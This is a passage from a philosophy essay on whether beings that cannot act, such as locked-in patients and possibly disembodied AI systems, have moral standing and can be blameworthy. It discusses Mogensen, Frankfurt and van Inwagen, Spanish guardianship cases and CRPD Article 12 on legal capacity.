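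His other argument uses David Chalmers's example of *Vulcans*, conscious creatures who have goals but never feel pleasure or pain. Killing any number of them to give a hamster a berry seems monstrous. Mogensen doubts that their consciousness alone explains this. He imagines an animal on the seabed whose whole mental life is one low, muffled tone. Killing it is at most slightly worse than killing an unconscious animal. He thinks the Vulcans' autonomy explains why killing them is so much worse.

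The first argument shows that respect and concern for welfare are different, but perhaps we owe respect only to beings that have a welfare. The Vulcans test this more directly, but people who imagine them may not leave out all feeling. Roughley's Disaffected Weather Watchers had standards for the weather but didn't mind whether it met them, and it was doubtful that they wanted anything. If a Vulcan doesn't mind whether it lives, it is less obvious why killing it would be wrong. Mogensen could reply that the Vulcan judges its projects worth finishing, since he argues that such judgements can make sense of what someone does without any feeling. The example therefore supports his view somewhat, but mainly for people who already find goals without feelings intelligible.

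Someone might hold that autonomy matters only in conscious beings. Mogensen worries that this would be a kind of prejudice against the unconscious. He also suggests that autonomy may require consciousness, in which case there are no autonomous unconscious beings to exclude. When someone sees snow in the garden, what the experience is like seems to help justify her belief that it has snowed. People with blindsight can often guess correctly about objects they have no experience of seeing, but they don't seem to have the same justification. If autonomy requires justified beliefs, and these ultimately depend on experience, every autonomous being is conscious. Mogensen presents this view as plausible but not established.

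Mogensen has AI partly in mind. Some theories say that emotions depend on sensing changes in one's own body, so a conscious AI system without a body might reason and plan but feel no emotion. A few months earlier, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues had argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that AI systems might soon be conscious or have what they call robust agency, and that either could be enough for moral standing. A system with robust agency pursues goals through states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Under more demanding definitions, it must also be able to reflect on these states and assess them rationally.

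These accounts mostly describe how a mind is organised. Artemis can use reflection to determine her behaviour, which sounds like outward action, but Mogensen also describes autonomy as being the author of one's own thoughts. He offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a being that failed one could still be autonomous. A system with robust agency has to pursue goals, but those goals can be purely mental, such as finishing a proof.

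Suppose someone cuts the cable that lets Artemis, a robot, control her limbs. If it was wrong to erase her before, cutting the cable can't make it permissible. Now suppose an engineer builds an exact copy of her mind without ever attaching a cable. The copy weighs reasons just as Artemis does, so it is hard to see why erasing it would be less wrong. This suggests that if autonomy gives Artemis moral standing, that standing doesn't depend on her outward actions. The example doesn't show that a mind could develop without acting, since the copy takes its mind from a being that acted.

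Respecting such a being would mean not erasing it, not secretly changing its values and not flooding its attention with noise, but it might not mean giving it an arm. Mogensen points out that a stranger who needs money for food has some claim on us, but no such claim if he wants it for his church, even if his church matters more to him. A being with no welfare might therefore have a claim to non-interference but only a weak claim to help. The motionless patient has a much stronger claim to help, because she suffers from being unable to speak.

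### Blame for the will and blame for the deed

If the motionless patient is a moral agent, she might also be blameworthy. John Locke discussed a related case in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke says he stays voluntarily, although he isn't free to leave. He adds that a paralysed man also sits still voluntarily as long as he prefers sitting still to moving.

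The man in the room could walk over and try the door, but he stays where he is because he wants to, so his preference helps explain what he does. The paralysed man would sit still whatever he preferred, so it seems more accurate to call him content to sit still than to say he does so voluntarily. This matters because people usually hold someone responsible for what happens only if his will helps explain it.

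In 1969 Harry Frankfurt used a similar example to argue that someone can be responsible for an action even if he couldn't have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to do something, and will make him do it if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt thinks Jones is responsible, because Black would have prevented him from doing otherwise but played no part in what he did.

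Critics ask how Black could know in advance what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, they say, the example assumes that Jones's choice was already determined. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. But even if Frankfurt's example shows that a person can be responsible without having alternatives, Jones both decides and acts, so the example doesn't show that someone can be responsible for a deed she never does.

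Peter van Inwagen's example from 1983 is closer to the motionless patient's situation. A man sees a robbery from his window, thinks of telephoning the police and decides not to get involved. Unknown to him, the telephone isn't working. Van Inwagen holds that the man isn't responsible for failing to call the police, though he may be responsible for not trying. Suppose the motionless patient hears that a nurse is about to give the man in the next bed the wrong drug. The patient dislikes the man and resolves not to warn him even if her voice comes back at that moment. She may be to blame for that resolution, though not for her silence.

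A person can also decide to do a wrong that she will never be able to do. Suppose the patient who plans her revenge on the doctor never recovers. She can't be to blame for ruining him, because his career continues undisturbed. Peter Abelard argued in the twelfth century that guilt lies in consenting to a wrong, and that doing it adds no further guilt. On his view, she is as guilty as if she had succeeded.

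Michael Zimmerman (2002) defends a similar position by distinguishing the *degree* of a person's responsibility from its *scope*. In his example, two men fire at their enemies with the same intention. One kills his victim, but a passing bird intercepts the other man's bullet. Zimmerman says the killer is responsible for more things, including a death, but is no more to blame than the other man.

This is plausible for the two gunmen, who both fired. But the patient has never had the chance to act on her resolution, and many people who decide on revenge turn back when they see their enemy's children, or find that they can't begin. At most, she is as much to blame as someone who has firmly decided on a wrong and not yet started. If she is certain that she will never move again, she may not even have an intention, only a fantasy.

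But she may still be to blame for how she treats the fantasy. Hatred that simply comes over her isn't her fault, but spending every afternoon feeding it when she could turn her attention elsewhere is something she does in thought. If she recovered and confessed this to the doctor, he could sensibly forgive her, and he couldn't if there were nothing to forgive.

The law is more lenient. Under a Roman maxim, nobody is punished for a thought. In English law, a person can be guilty of attempting a crime even if the crime was impossible, as when a thief reaches into an empty pocket, but only if he has done something more than merely preparatory. The motionless patient has done nothing of that kind. This leniency makes sense because intentions are hard to prove, people need room to change their minds, and a state that punished thoughts would be frightening. These are reasons for others not to punish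 her, but they don't show that she can't be blameworthy.

A being with no means of action could also be to blame for what it does in thought, for instance if it knowingly ignored a mistake in a proof. But it is unlikely to be guilty of planning revenge, because its intentions towards others would be too vague.

### When a court replaces someone's will

Courts have had to decide whether a paralysed person's will counts in law. *Technology, legal knowledge and citizenship* (Domínguez Rubio and Lezaun, 2014) compares the cases of two Spanish men with locked-in syndrome. Under Spanish law at the time, a court could declare a person "totally incapable" and appoint a guardian whose will replaced theirs. The person then lost the right to vote, make contracts and manage their property.

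A court in Galicia declared one of the men, Mauricio, totally incapable in 1997. He appealed, and a forensic report found that he could make decisions in every area of his life and needed help only to carry them out. To show the judges that he could communicate, he spelled out "today is Thursday" by slightly lowering his head and eyes when a nurse pointed to the right letter on a card. The Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2004 and left him under his mother's guardianship. It held that his communication wasn't spontaneous, because it depended on other people, and that it might be enough for dealing with his carers but not for governing himself.

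The other man, José C., had a stroke in 1999, when he was 33. His doctors thought he was in a vegetative state until his wife noticed a pattern in the movements of one finger. A court declared him totally incapable in 2000. With physiotherapy he regained control of the finger and learned to use an adapted computer mouse. He spoke through a synthetic voice, managed his bank accounts online and wrote a book. He appealed after noticing that residents of his nursing home whose minds had clearly deteriorated could still vote. The court restored his rights, finding that he had kept his will in full. It appointed someone to help him carry out his decisions, but not to make them for him.

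According to the medical evidence, both men had a will, but only José C. could act in ways that judges recognised as his own. Domínguez Rubio and Lezaun conclude that the person himself is distributed across his body, his devices and the people who care for him. The judgment in José C.'s case supports a simpler explanation, that the will was his and the computer helped him express it. But Domínguez Rubio and Lezaun are right to worry about a system that restores full citizenship to a man with expensive equipment but not to one with a laminated card.

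The Supreme Court had some reason to doubt that the words were Mauricio's. In 2009 newspapers reported that Rom Houben, a Belgian whom doctors had wrongly thought unconscious for more than twenty years, was typing messages while a therapist supported his hand. In later tests he couldn't type the names of things he had seen while the therapist was out of the room, which showed that the messages weren't his. A similar test could have shown whether Mauricio was choosing the letters. But the court also treated Mauricio's need for help as evidence that he couldn't govern himself, which is the assumption about independence that Reader criticises.

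The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, rejects this approach. Its Article 12, set out in *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, explains that legal capacity includes *legal standing*, the ability to hold rights, and *legal agency*, the ability to exercise them. Laws often grant disabled people standing but not agency, for example by letting a woman own a house but not recognising her decision to sell it. The Committee holds that everyone has both simply by being human, and that poor decision-making skills are no reason to take either away.

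The Committee therefore wants states to abolish guardianship of the kind imposed on Mauricio and to support people in making their own decisions. Support can include unusual methods of communication, help from trusted people, and statements written in advance. If nobody can find out what someone wants, others should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, not their own view of her best interests. Spain abolished declarations of incapacity in 2021, but a document from the International Disability Alliance (2025) records the Committee's concern that people in Kiribati still rely on their families and others to decide for them.

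This approach would have helped Mauricio, who could say what he wanted. The motionless patient can't, so her brother would have to infer her wishes from what she said before her stroke. Critics can reasonably say that he would then be deciding for her, even if he tried to decide as she would. He also can't know whether she has changed her mind. Suppose she once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, but now wants to go on living. If he follows her old instructions, he will believe he is doing what she wants, but she will die against her will.
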